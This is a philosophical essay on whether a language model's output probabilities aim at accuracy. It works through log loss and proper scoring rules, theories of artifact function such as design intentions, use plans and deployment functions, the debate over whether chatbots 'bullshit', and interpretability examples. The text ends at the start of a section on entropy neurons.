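# Whose aim is accuracy? Designers' intentions and a trained network's own functions

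## Functions, scoring rules and the question of whose aim it is

A large language model is a neural network, made of simple computing units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it outputs probabilities for what comes next. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting the weights to lower a penalty, usually log loss. Statisticians like log loss because no stated probabilities can have a lower average penalty than the true ones.

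Suppose a trained network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a kind of event that happens seven times in ten. One could say that the network has failed at something, as a heart fails when it skips a beat. One could also say that the network is working properly, since it turned inputs into outputs exactly as its weights determine, and that only the people who built it hoping for accurate probabilities have a complaint. People on both sides can agree on every number the network produces and still disagree about whether the inaccurate one is a fault and, if so, by whose standard. Philosophers have drawn some useful distinctions in much the same argument about hearts, corkscrews and vending machines.

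### Function, effect and fault

A thing's function is what it is supposed to do, so failing to do it counts as a fault and not just as a different behaviour. The heart's function is to pump blood. Its thumping noise is only an effect, even though doctors find it useful. A heart that pumped silently would have nothing wrong with it, but one that moved no blood would be seriously defective, even if it still thumped.

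Malfunction is the test case for any theory of functions. Nanay (2013) notes in *Artifact Categorization and the Modal Theory of Artifact Function* that a heart still has the function of pumping when it skips a beat, and a broken corkscrew is still for opening bottles. So a thing's function cannot be whatever it does, or even whatever it is able to do. Some philosophers use "function" in a thinner sense, called causal-role function, to mean what a part contributes to some capacity of a larger system. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out, if such a role is just one of the dispositions a part actually has, then a part that loses the disposition also loses the role, and so cannot malfunction.

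Much ordinary talk about tools depends on the thicker sense. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, lists what that sense has to cover: things nobody has used yet, accidental effects, one-off uses, and the difference between being defective and never having had a function. A fire extinguisher that hangs on a wall for twenty years is for putting out fires throughout, and it does not become a bad doorstop if someone props a door open with it.

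Functional norms are not moral norms. A thumbscrew, the torture device, malfunctions if it has rusted open, but nobody need want it repaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article notes that philosophers who explain mental content through functions treat functional norms as descriptions, from which no "ought" follows without further premises. An accuracy aim, in the sense that matters here, is a norm of this kind, under which an output is faulty to the extent that it is inaccurate. It doesn't require a conscious goal, just as a heart can pump without wanting to.

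Corkscrews and language models, unlike hearts, are artifacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition of an artifact as something that someone intentionally makes, by modifying some material, for a purpose. Wood shavings do not qualify because the carver does not mean to make them, and a stick thrown for a dog does not qualify because nobody has altered it. A trained network qualifies fairly easily, since a company intends to make it, changes billions of weights in the process and has a purpose for it. It is less obvious whether the parts inside the network qualify, since no engineer designed them.

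### Borrowed meaning

A second distinction concerns what it takes for one thing to be about another, as a belief or a map can be about Paris. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a word that covers much more than intentions. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) gives the usual way of separating derived from original intentionality. The needle of a petrol gauge is about the fuel in the tank, but plausibly only because of its relation to something more basic, the thoughts of people. Aboutness that depends on other things in this way is derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that can't be explained in terms of other things that are about something.

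The best-known example is in Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987). It describes an American vending machine, the "two-bitser", that enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug triggers the same state, and people then say that the machine has made a mistake. Suppose the machine is shipped to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa had the same weight, thickness and metal as the American coin. Its mechanism has not changed, but it is now supposed to accept balboas, and an American quarter that triggers the state is the error. On this account, the shared intention of the people who design, own and use the machine makes it a detector of one coin and not the other.

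Most people find this easy to accept about vending machines. It is harder to say what follows for a device whose inner workings came from a long process of correction against a standard, and the two-bitser case does not answer that by itself. Dennett and Haugeland thought the most promising approach was to deny that human mental states have any special underived meaning either.

### Predicting the next token

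A language model works with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each point in a text, the network uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which most of the probability might go to "be". To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

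The network learns to do this in pre-training, from text and code that often runs to trillions of words. Each prediction is checked against the token that came next in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers then train it on chosen examples of good answers and on human rankings of its replies. The guarantee about true probabilities applies to log loss as developers use it in pre-training.

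### Log loss

Write q(x) for the probability that the network gave to the token x that in fact occurred. The log loss is

L = −log q(x).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is measured in nats. It is 0 for a token to which the network gave probability 1, about 0.69 for one at 0.5, and about 4.6 for one at 0.01. Only the probability given to the token that occurred affects the score. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call such a score strictly local and note that the log score is essentially the only proper scoring rule with this property. The log score suits text well because a page shows which word came next but not how likely the alternatives were.

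Engineers add up the losses at every position in a corpus. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) states that lowering this total is the same as raising the likelihood of the data, or lowering what machine-learning papers call cross-entropy. This equivalence makes the procedure familiar to statisticians.

A scoring rule is any formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, it is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution from which the outcome comes, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Log loss is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let p be the true distribution and q the stated one. The expected loss is the sum over all outcomes of p(x) times −log q(x).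 Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

Σ p(x)·(−log q(x)) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of p, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. It does not contain q, so no forecaster can change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is never negative. This follows from the fact that log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting q(x)/p(x) for t, multiplying by p(x) and summing over the outcomes that can occur shows that minus the divergence is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x). That difference is at most zero, because the p's add up to one and the q's to no more than one. The divergence is zero only if q(x) = p(x) everywhere, so the expected loss is lowest only when q equals p.

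For a binary outcome, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives the log loss as −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it does not, where q is the predicted probability of the event.

| Stated probability | Cost if it happens | Cost if it does not | Average cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |

If an event happens seven times in ten, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.611, which is the entropy. Saying 0.9 raises the average to 0.765, and the extra 0.154 is the divergence. This overconfident forecaster does worse on average than someone who always says 0.5, but still has a lower loss than the 0.7 forecaster on the seven occasions in ten when the event happens. The error is about a frequency, so it shows up only in the average, not in any single outcome.

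Many sensible-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and the forecaster's penalty is 1 − q(x), which shrinks as the probability given to the actual outcome grows. The average penalty is 0.42 for saying 0.7, 0.34 for saying 0.9 and 0.30 for saying 1, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. But log loss is only one of many strictly proper rules. Another is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. In the same example, its average penalty is 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.25 for saying 0.9. Dawid and Musio show how to derive a proper score from almost any decision problem, by grading a forecast on the loss someone would suffer after acting as if it were true.

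According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), statisticians in the 1970s developed these scores into a principled way of assessing forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology, and into a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Dawid and Musio introduce them as a game in which a forecaster has beliefs, announces a distribution and then receives a penalty, and a proper rule is meant to encourage honesty. A weather forecaster in this game already has an opinion and already wants to keep the penalty down, whereas a network at the start of training has random weights and no evident opinion to report honestly. Training uses the same inequality for estimation, but with p as the source of the data instead of anyone's beliefs, so the talk of honesty and encouragement does not automatically carry over. The proof shows where the minimum is, but a real network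 may be too small, or trained on too little text, to reach it.

### Source, content and ownership

"Do the outputs aim at accuracy?" runs together three questions that can have independent answers.

One question is what gives the outputs a function, something they are supposed to do. The obvious candidates are the intentions of the people who make and use the network, and the history of training that shaped it. Millière and Buckner mention both as ways the internal states of artificial systems might acquire functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) favours training, arguing that a configuration of weights has its function because of its role in minimising the loss, much as an organ has its function because of what evolution selected it for.

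That may be right, but the propriety of a scoring rule is no evidence for it. If a network with random weights spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, its log loss will average about 10.8 nats per token. That is a very poor score, but the network has not malfunctioned, because it has not yet acquired a function. If an engineer gets a sign wrong and trains a network to raise its log loss, the scoring rule is still proper and the proof still holds, but the training drives the outputs away from the true frequencies. If training gives outputs a function, it does so through what was done to the network and why, and the theorem covers neither.

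Inferring a network's function directly from its training objective also deserves some suspicion. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy" of concluding that a network only predicts tokens from the fact that developers pre-train it to predict them. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts that the training objective makes it correct to call a language model a next-token predictor and not merely a number cruncher, but argues that the same reasoning also supports describing the model as more than a next-token predictor.

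The question of content is what the outputs are supposed to match. In the proof, p is whatever distribution the outcomes come from. If the outcomes are tokens from web pages, p is a pattern in how people write. *Beyond Binary Rewards* instead uses verdicts on whether a model's answer was correct, so p is the chance of being right. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the difference matters when interpreting the outputs. If seven in ten writers finish a sentence with a popular falsehood, a network that puts 0.7 on the false ending matches the text perfectly and gets the best expected log loss available, but someone who reads the 0.7 as a degree of confidence in the claim will be misled.

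Even if the training data contained no falsehoods, the step from tokens to claims would need further argument. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) observes that output probabilities attach to tokens, whereas degrees of belief attach to propositions, and that "Yes" is only one of several tokens that would affirm the same proposition. A natural fix is to add up the probabilities of all the equivalent answers, but this is a further assumption and not part of the score. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) raises the more basic worry that if a network's inputs, outputs and training are nearly all text, it is hard to see at first how its states could represent anything except text.

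Even if the outputs have a function, and that function is to match the frequencies of text, the standard might belong to the network or only to the people around it. Someone might say that a language model is a two-bitser with a much wider range of inputs, and that its 0.9 is a mistake only because its makers wanted 0.7. Someone else might agree about the function and its content but reply that the standard comes from how the network was formed, so it would remain even if the makers lost interest.

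The source of a network's function matters if its aim is supposed to have original intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory meant to explain original intentionality would be circular if it relied on functions that depend on somebody's intentions. A function that came purely from the lab's plans therefore could not explain an aim of this kind. A function that came from training might do better, but the lab planned the training too, and picked log loss because it wanted accurate probabilities.

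## The view that makers' and users' intentions fix a model's function

On the simplest intentionalist theory, an artifact's function is whatever its designer intended it to do. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because its designer wanted something that would open bottles. If the same is true of a language model, we can find out whether its probabilities are supposed to be accurate by asking the people who built it. Eaton rejects this theory but reports that it dominates the small philosophical literature on artifact functions. Eaton quotes a version by the philosopher Valerie Hardcastle, who holds that we can find out what a microwave oven is for just by talking to the microwave engineers.

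The theory deals well with breakage and disuse, since neither changes what the designer intended. Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, describes an extreme case, the fire escapes on nineteenth-century New York tenements. Many were flammable or blocked, and people were often unable or unwilling to climb down them. Tenants used them for drying washing and sleeping. They were still for escaping fires, which was why the city required them and made it an offence to clutter them with household goods.

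Eaton's main objection is metaphysical. Wanting something is a state of an engineer's mind, and Eaton thinks it would take "magic or something like it" to get that state into a lump of steel. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, offers what amounts to a reply. Having a function is a relation between an object and its surroundings, including the people who design and use it, so nothing has to get into the steel. Similarly, a bicycle can be stolen property even if the theft left no mark on its frame. The reply seems right, but it means that nobody could discover a network's aim by inspecting its weights alone. If two labs arrived at identical weights for different purposes, their networks would have different functions.

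Intending a thing to have a function is not enough to give it one, though. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The result is not a spacecraft, because matchsticks could never make one. Similarly, a lab does not make its network an oracle, even a defective one, by calling it an oracle. So intentionalists need to explain whose intentions count, and what else has to be true for those intentions to fix a function.

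### What the author had in mind

*Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (Koslicki 2023) examines accounts on which an artifact is whatever its original designer or maker intended it to be. In the philosopher Amie Thomasson's version, something is a chair only if it results from a largely successful intention to make a chair. The maker's idea of what a chair is must largely agree with earlier makers' ideas, and the maker must try to give the object the features that matter for being a chair. Inventors of a new kind of thing have no earlier makers to agree with, so they can fail to build what they had in mind but can't be wrong about what would count as success, much as parents can't be wrong about the name they are giving their child.

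If the inventors of neural language models meant to create a device that gives accurate probabilities for the next word, accuracy would be a success condition for the whole kind. It would also apply to later engineers' models, as long as those engineers meant to build the same kind of device. On this view, the intention must largely succeed, which explains why a network with random weights is not yet a language model, rather than a defective one.

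Koslicki thinks authors have less authority than this. In one example, Alexander Graham Bell intends the telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing, but later users use it for long-distance conversation. If Bell's intention fixed the telephone's function, every telephone since would be a hearing aid. Eaton gives a similar example, Thomas Edison, who saw the phonograph as a tool for dictation, talking books and recording the last words of the dying, and thought of music almost as an afterthought.

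An intentionalist could say that Bell intended something more general, a device for turning sound into electronic signals. Koslicki replies that this misdescribes an inventor with a specific aim. Adding conversation as a second function of the same device would make today's hearing aids and telephones one kind of thing. Letting either makers or users fix the function gives no answer when they disagree. Koslicki takes a reply by the philosopher Simon Evnine more seriously. Evnine holds that people who deliberately use a thing against its existing norms can create a new kind of artifact if their practice becomes established, which would make users the inventors of the modern telephone.

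Something similar may have happened with language models. If people began to ask a text predictor questions, and kept doing so until everyone expected answers, then on Evnine's account they created a new artifact out of the same weights. Its success conditions need not mention word frequencies. This account keeps the link between function and intention, but only by making function depend on whichever practice prevails. That is close to the view of critics of intentionalism, notably the philosopher Beth Preston, who traces functions to patterns of use and reproduction.

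### The design brief

Preston also asks why a designer's purpose should count for more than a user's. Bamford answers that it does so because designers are obliged to serve the user's purposes, as expressed in the design brief, and not because they are privileged. For Bamford, a brief is a set of requirements that an artifact has to meet under certain conditions. Some requirements concern cost or deadlines, while the functional requirements concern what the artifact is supposed to do. The artifact's function is to satisfy the functional requirements under those conditions. The brief may be vague, incomplete or unwritten.

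For pre-training, a brief might require a network that gives each token a probability close to its frequency in similar contexts, on text of the same sort as the training data. Inaccuracy is a fault under that brief, but only in the specified conditions. Poor probabilities for a language that barely occurs in the training data would fall outside C, so they would not count against the network, just as collapsing under a parked lorry would not count against a fire escape. A different brief might require only replies that customers find helpful, at a price they will pay. Since that brief doesn't mention probabilities, an inaccurate one would be a fault only if it led to unhelpful replies.

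Briefs also help account for artifacts that could never do what people meant them to do. Preston holds that if the first can opener had failed to open cans, it would have had no function, because it would have had neither the capacity nor a history of use. Bamford finds such verdicts hard to accept, and asks why anyone would test a prototype that did not already have a function. Preston later allowed for "phantom functions", which belong to things that people keep making for an effect they never have. Bamford's example is a once popular lotion for male baldness. The lotion neither grew hair nor made anyone taller, but it failed only in not growing hair. Preston can point to how people used the lotion, but their aim was again what made that use a treatment for baldness.

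This is probably the intentionalists' strongest argument, because we cannot use a record of actual effects to distinguish between two effects that never happened. It matters for language models because no real network can be perfectly accurate. If a thing's function had to be something it can do, no model would have the function of matching the true frequencies exactly. Bamford's view allows for such a function, though a sensible brief would specify closeness instead of perfection.

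### Use plans and the ICE conditions

The most detailed intentionalist theory, by the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, starts from actions. A use plan is a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal, at least some of which involve handling objects. To make coffee, for example, someone puts water in a coffee pot and fills a filter with grounds. Designers devise use plans and communicate them to users. They often also describe a new object to go with the plan, but they don't have to.

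Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, give conditions for justifiably ascribing a function. An agent may ascribe the capacity to Φ to an object x as its function, relative to a use plan p and a body of support A, if and only if the agent meets three conditions:

- Condition I: the agent believes that x can Φ, and that p reaches its goals partly because x can Φ.
- Condition C: the agent can justify both beliefs by appeal to A.
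- Condition E: the agent has either passed p on to others and vouched for these beliefs, or received p along with testimony that its designer holds them.

In *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) explain that the letters in "ICE" stand for the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories from which they borrowed. De Ridder adds that A, the support for ascribing a function, can be quite modest. An engineer may have scientific explanations and test results, while an ordinary buyer may have read only the label on the box.

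A programmer who wants to compress a large archive of text might run a language model over it, read off the probability of each token, and give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. With a good coding method, a token x takes up about −log₂ q(x) bits, where q(x) is the probability the model assigned to it. This is the model's log loss, measured in bits. The plan therefore relies on the model's capacity to give probabilities that match the frequencies of tokens, and the programmer can justify believing in that capacity by measuring the loss on fresh text. If the programmer learned the method from the people who devised it, condition E holds as well. Under this plan, inaccuracy is a fault that lengthens the file by an amount that can be calculated. For example, assigning a probability of 0.9 to an event that happens seven times in ten adds about 0.22 bits per event, on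 average.

Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters is following a different plan, and may never see a probability. This user ascribes to the system the capacity to write usable letters, based on the company's word and some experience. For this use, an inaccurate probability is at most an indirect fault. If the system always picks the most likely token, raising that token's probability from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't change the letter. If the system draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, a stock phrase will turn up nine times in ten instead of seven. The letters become slightly more monotonous, which some users might prefer.

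Suppose a clinic asks the model whether a diagnosis is correct, and reads a probability of 0.9 on the token "yes" as a 90% chance that it is. The staff believe that the model can estimate this chance, so they meet condition I. They don't meet condition C, because a low log loss on web pages doesn't justify that belief. However much they rely on the model, they would need to compare its probabilities with confirmed diagnoses before they could justifiably ascribe this function to it.

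Functions are therefore relative to plans. Houkes and Vermaas accept this, and give the example of aspirin, which is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under another. Likewise, a network could have the function of giving accurate probabilities under a plan to use it for compression but not under a plan to use it for writing letters. To limit this relativity, Houkes and Vermaas call a use proper if it follows a socially established plan, typically one that acknowledged designers devised and communicated. For a commercial chatbot, that plan is presumably conversation. A base model's users are often engineers who intend to train it further and have their own plans for it.

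Malfunction complicates this theory. De Ridder considers a telephone from which a practical joker has removed the microphone. The owner can ascribe the function of carrying conversations to it until they discover the joke, but then they no longer believe that it has the capacity, so condition I fails. De Ridder therefore lets the agent believe instead that the object *should* have the capacity, either because it would have had it without the interference or because of what the designers communicated. Nobody interfered with a network that came out of training overconfident, so its 0.9 can count as a malfunction only if the designers gave users reason to expect accurate probabilities.

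Bamford doubts that use plans cover enough. The lighting at a play is there to affect the audience, but the audience does not follow a plan for using it. Likewise, someone who comes across a machine-written product review is not using the model, but may be the person its owner wanted to reach. For Bamford, a use plan is only part of the designer's response to the brief.

### Layers of human intent

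Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, defends the idea that everything in a trained system goes back to human intentions. People choose an objective before learning can begin, and other people's choices add to it later. Hilbert sorts these choices into five layers. Layer 0 is the objective, and layer 1 covers the training data, the architecture and the training that shapes the model's behaviour. At layer 2 a company deploys the model with instructions and safeguards, at layer 3 a user writes a prompt, and layer 4 is the duty to monitor for harm and correct it. On this view, an output combines all these human intentions and expresses none of the machine's own. Hilbert thinks the only exception would be a system that could replace its goals with ones that owed nothing to human input, and that no such system exists.

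Hilbert asks who is legally responsible when AI does harm, but the answer does not directly settle what an AI's function is. People are often responsible for effects that are not their products' functions. Houkes and Vermaas distinguish a car's function of transporting people from its noise and pollution, but the manufacturer may still be responsible for the pollution. Hilbert also holds developers liable for kinds of harm they could foresee, even unintended ones. The same chain of human choices produces a network's accurate and inaccurate outputs, so we can't tell from that chain alone which outputs are faulty. Courts can also divide liability among several companies according to what each contributed, but it is hard to see how fault in an output could be divided this way, with a probability being 60% faulty because the developer wanted accuracy and 40% fine because the deployer didn't care.

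Hilbert's comparison with dice is more useful here. The manufacturer of a fair die chooses the odds without choosing any particular throw, and a language model is in effect a die with an enormous number of sides. An intention about odds can set a standard for odds, since a die that lands on six a third of the time is defective even though no single six is a mistake. But a manufacturer of dice knows that the right figure is one in six, whereas no engineer knows the right probability for most tokens. The engineer is more like someone who tells a workshop to copy whatever odds the dice in a certain box have. That is a legitimate intention, and if engineers have it, a particular probability in the model's output can be faulty even though nobody ever thought about it.

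### What engineers want from log loss

Engineers may not have this intention. Some may choose log loss because they want accurate probabilities. Others may choose it for convenience, since ordinary text supplies the right answer to every prediction, so nobody has to label anything. Still others may want a program that writes useful text and use log loss as a means to that end. Hilbert's description of next-token prediction as a "human-chosen proxy" for learning to generate language fits this last group best.

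| What the engineers wanted | What the probabilities are for | Is 0.9 a fault for a token that occurs seven times in ten? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities for text | Matching frequencies in text | Yes |
| A convenient training signal | Guiding changes to the weights | Not once training is over |
| A useful writing program | Helping to pick good tokens | Only if the writing suffers |
| Reliable confidence in claims | Showing how likely a claim is to be true | Depends on how often such claims are true |

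A model can predict a proxy well and still fail at its purpose. Hilbert mentions a US healthcare algorithm that helped decide which patients got extra care. Its designers had it optimise for past healthcare costs instead of health needs, and the Black patients ended up sicker than the White ones. The algorithm may have worked well if its function was to predict costs, but it was defective if its function was to find the people who most needed care, and in that case better cost predictions would not necessarily have helped.

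Someone might object that an engineer who uses log loss to get a useful writing program must also intend low log loss. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who called it nonsense to pretend that one doesn't intend the means to one's chosen end. She was surely right, but that alone doesn't make low loss the finished network's function. A smith who forges a sword intends the blade to glow red, though a sword isn't for glowing. However, the sword has cooled by the time anyone fights with it, while a base model still uses the probabilities it learned in training, and it writes plausible text largely because they are roughly right. In Houkes and Vermaas's terms, the writing plan succeeds partly because of the model's capacity to give roughly accurate probabilities. So an engineer who only wants a good writing program still has some reason to say that a base model is for giving accurate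 probabilities, as far as these help the writing.

Intentions also depend on how people think of what they are doing. An engineer who watches the loss fall but has never heard of proper scoring rules intends to lower the loss. This engineer may not also intend the model's probabilities to match frequencies, even though matching them minimizes the expected loss.

A large lab also has no single engineer to ask. According to Koslicki, Preston objects to the usual picture of a designer who works out a complete plan and then simply carries it out, because most human action is collaborative and improvised. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, admits that the use-plan analysis does not cover teamwork. But it does offer a way to choose among many people's purposes, by counting only the plans that designers communicate. Houkes gives the example of Spencer Silver, who was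 looking for a strong glue and produced a very weak one, which another designer found ideal for removable notes. The material failed under the plan for a glue and succeeded under the plan for the notes, and any other intentions people had along the way are irrelevant. This restriction also excludes commercial motives. A company may make mobile phones to increase its market share, but Houkes and Vermaas point out that this should not lead anyone to classify the phones as market-share enlargers.

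This works less well for an internal technical choice such as a loss function. A lab may never mention log loss to its chatbot's users, and its engineers may have copied the choice from an earlier project without thinking about it. The only communicated plan that relies on accurate probabilities may then be one that engineers share among themselves.

### Did anyone design ChatGPT to tell the truth?

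The best-known dispute about the purpose of a language model concerns truth. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that bullshitters need not say anything false, but they misrepresent what they are up to. Hicks and colleagues emphasize indifference to truth. They argue that the program cannot care about truth, and that its designers built it to produce text that looks like statements of fact, whether or not the statements are true.

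If they are right about the design, a false answer is not a malfunction. But the probabilities could still aim at accuracy, because their function could be to match the frequencies of text, including popular falsehoods.

Hicks and colleagues' claim about design is hard to fault as a description of pre-training, but more doubtful as a claim about the product. Bamford points out that consumer law relies on implied briefs, and cites an Australian regulator's rule that goods should do "all the things someone would normally expect them to do". If a company sells a chatbot as a source of answers, buyers will normally expect most of the answers to be true, so truth is part of the brief and a chatbot that invents a court case is defective. Hicks and colleagues could reply that the company only wanted the chatbot to seem knowledgeable. On Bamford's view, that would not help the company much, because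 a designer's job is to serve the buyer's purposes.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy*, argues that the bullshit critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge holds that the earlier published replies by Fisher, by Tigard, and by Gunkel and Coghlan met the argument on its own terms only in part or not at all. Routledge also uses the dispute to distinguish several models of function, drawing on Houkes and Vermaas and on Larry Wright, who explained a thing's function by the consequences that account for its being there. The choice among these models makes a practical difference. Suppose a teacher follows a company's published advice on using its chatbot to write quizzes, and has checked enough of the answers to trust them. On the ICE theory, this teacher can justifiably say that giving correct answers is one of the chatbot's functions,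 even if the engineers who chose log loss did not intend this.

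## Whether parts that no engineer designed have functions

A lab can intend its model to give accurate probabilities, but nobody at the lab intends any particular neuron, one of the network's simple computing units, to do anything. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, and training sets the weights. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the parts of a trained network take on specialised roles that programmers don't usually anticipate. They recommend studying large networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour down into smaller jobs, finding the part that does each job, and interfering with that part to see what changes. These parts may be circuits that run across many neurons and layers, rather than parts the engineers laid out.

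One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. CLIP may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this, but researchers could explain it once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words. Suppose one of these neurons responds to phones and to the word "phone". If it has no function, it can't misfire. If its function is to detect phones, it misfires on the labeled apple, but if its function is to detect anything connected with phones, it is working correctly.

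### Hurshman's argument

In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), the philosopher Hurshman argues that the parts of opaque networks have no functions that come from anyone's intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, gives the reason as engineers' lack of the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. In steps, the argument is:

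1. A part has an intended function only if the engineers have beliefs about how that part works and what it contributes.
2. Engineers have no such beliefs about the parts of an opaque neural network.
3. So those parts have no intended functions.

The first premise resembles the ICE theory's requirement that anyone who ascribes a function to an object must believe the object has the relevant capacity. The premise fits ordinary engineering well. A watchmaker who fits a spring believes it will drive the hands, which is why driving the hands is the spring's function. If a grain of sand gets into the case and happens to steady a loose wheel, the watch may keep better time, but the watchmaker has no beliefs about the sand, and it would be strange to say the sand is for steadying the wheel.

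The second premise may be true now and false later. Kästner and Crook treat opacity as a lack of knowledge, which varies between people and over time. If an engineer learns what a neuron does and keeps it in the model for that reason, the premise becomes false for that engineer and that neuron. The neuron would then get its intended function when somebody understood it. Intended functions may well depend on understanding in this way, though the heart's function does not, since hearts were for pumping blood long before William Harvey worked out the circulation.

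Even if both premises are true, the conclusion covers only the intended functions of parts. A network's output probabilities could still have the function of matching the true frequencies because the engineers wanted them to match. The parts could also have functions from another source, such as the network's training.

### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* accepts that engineers don't know about the parts but rejects the first premise. It defines a system's deployment functions as whatever people design, deploy or use the system to do. Whatever a component does to help the system perform one of these functions is a deployment function of that component. So if a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is one of the chatbot's functions, even if its developers trained it to predict the next token. A part that helps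 it answer them also has a function, even if nobody knows the part exists.

The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the minerals help it do so by forming the plates. According to the abstract, the minerals therefore have the function of forming the plates.

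This is persuasive, though perhaps not only for the reason given. Roman builders presumably kept to their recipe because the concrete lasted. If so, the minerals' effect helps to explain why builders kept using them, and a theory based on history would give the minerals the same function. The first batch ever mixed is a better test, because no earlier success explains its ingredients. If its makers wanted it to withstand the sea, the deployment account says that its minerals already had their function, but I suspect that fewer people would find this obvious.

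The abstract sets three requirements for a theory of functions meant to explain what the parts of an AI system represent. The first is normativity, which means that a part can malfunction and not merely behave differently. The second is misrepresentation, which means that a part whose function is to carry information about something should count as misrepresenting that thing when it fails to do so. The third is explanatory relevance. The abstract grants that functions based on history meet the first two requirements, but argues that only deployment functions meet the third. Researchers study the insides of networks to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models, so they want to know how a part contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from the role it acquired in training.

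Kästner and Crook's case for studying networks fits this description, since their main concern is safety. An airport that used a system like CLIP to look for weapons would need to know whether a paper label could fool it, whatever its training had rewarded. But many researchers study base models that nobody has deployed for a particular purpose. These researchers care about the training task, next-token prediction, and measure each part's effect on it.

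### Why causal roles are not enough

Someone who cares only about how a network works now might prefer causal-role functions, the contributions that parts make to a system's capacities. The philosopher Robert Cummins's 1975 account of them requires no intentions or history. The abstract's author thinks such functions are too weak because they set no standard. CLIP's word-reading neurons might contribute to its capacity to recognise shops from their signs, and they also contribute to its capacity to mistake labelled apples for phones. On Cummins's account, both contributions can be functions. The deployment account can treat them differently, because people want CLIP to recognise things and don't want it to be fooled.

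The definition of component functions less clearly allows for malfunction. A part has the function of F-ing if it contributes by F-ing. Taken literally, this means that a part that has stopped F-ing no longer has that function and so can't be failing at it, which is the same problem that causal roles have. According to the abstract, a part instead malfunctions if it fails to make its "characteristic contribution", but the account then needs a way to determine which contribution is characteristic. For a part that usually works, it could be what the part usually does. If a disk error damages one copy of a model, it could be what the same part does in the other copies. A part that was useless when training ended has never worked and has no working copies, so the account has trouble calling it defective even if the whole system does badly because of it.

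### Useful accidents and new uses

The deployment account doesn't make every useful effect a function. The computers that run a chatbot give off heat, which may warm the building, but the heat doesn't help the chatbot answer questions. But if the owner starts to rely on the heat, heating the building becomes a function of the system, because the definition counts any use. Houkes and Vermaas restrict proper use to established plans, and it would be sensible to add that restriction here.

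The account has more trouble with accidents that help with the intended task. The grain of sand contributes to timekeeping by steadying the wheel, so on this account steadying the wheel is its function. A network could contain many such accidents. Suppose one part of a chatbot makes old buildings seem fifty years older than they are, and another makes them seem fifty years younger. The errors cancel, so each helps the chatbot give correct dates, and the account implies that each part has the function of being wrong by fifty years. This verdict has some merit, because an engineer who repaired only one of the parts would make the chatbot worse, but the cancellation looks more like luck than like two parts performing their functions.

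A part can also gain or lose a function without changing, since its function depends on what people use the whole system for. This may be harmless for functions alone, as with aspirin. But the abstract also uses functions to determine what parts represent. Many customers can use the same model at once, so the same activity in the same neuron could represent one thing for one customer and something else, or nothing, for another.

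### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer of language models bear directly on accuracy. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, or how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how they do this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

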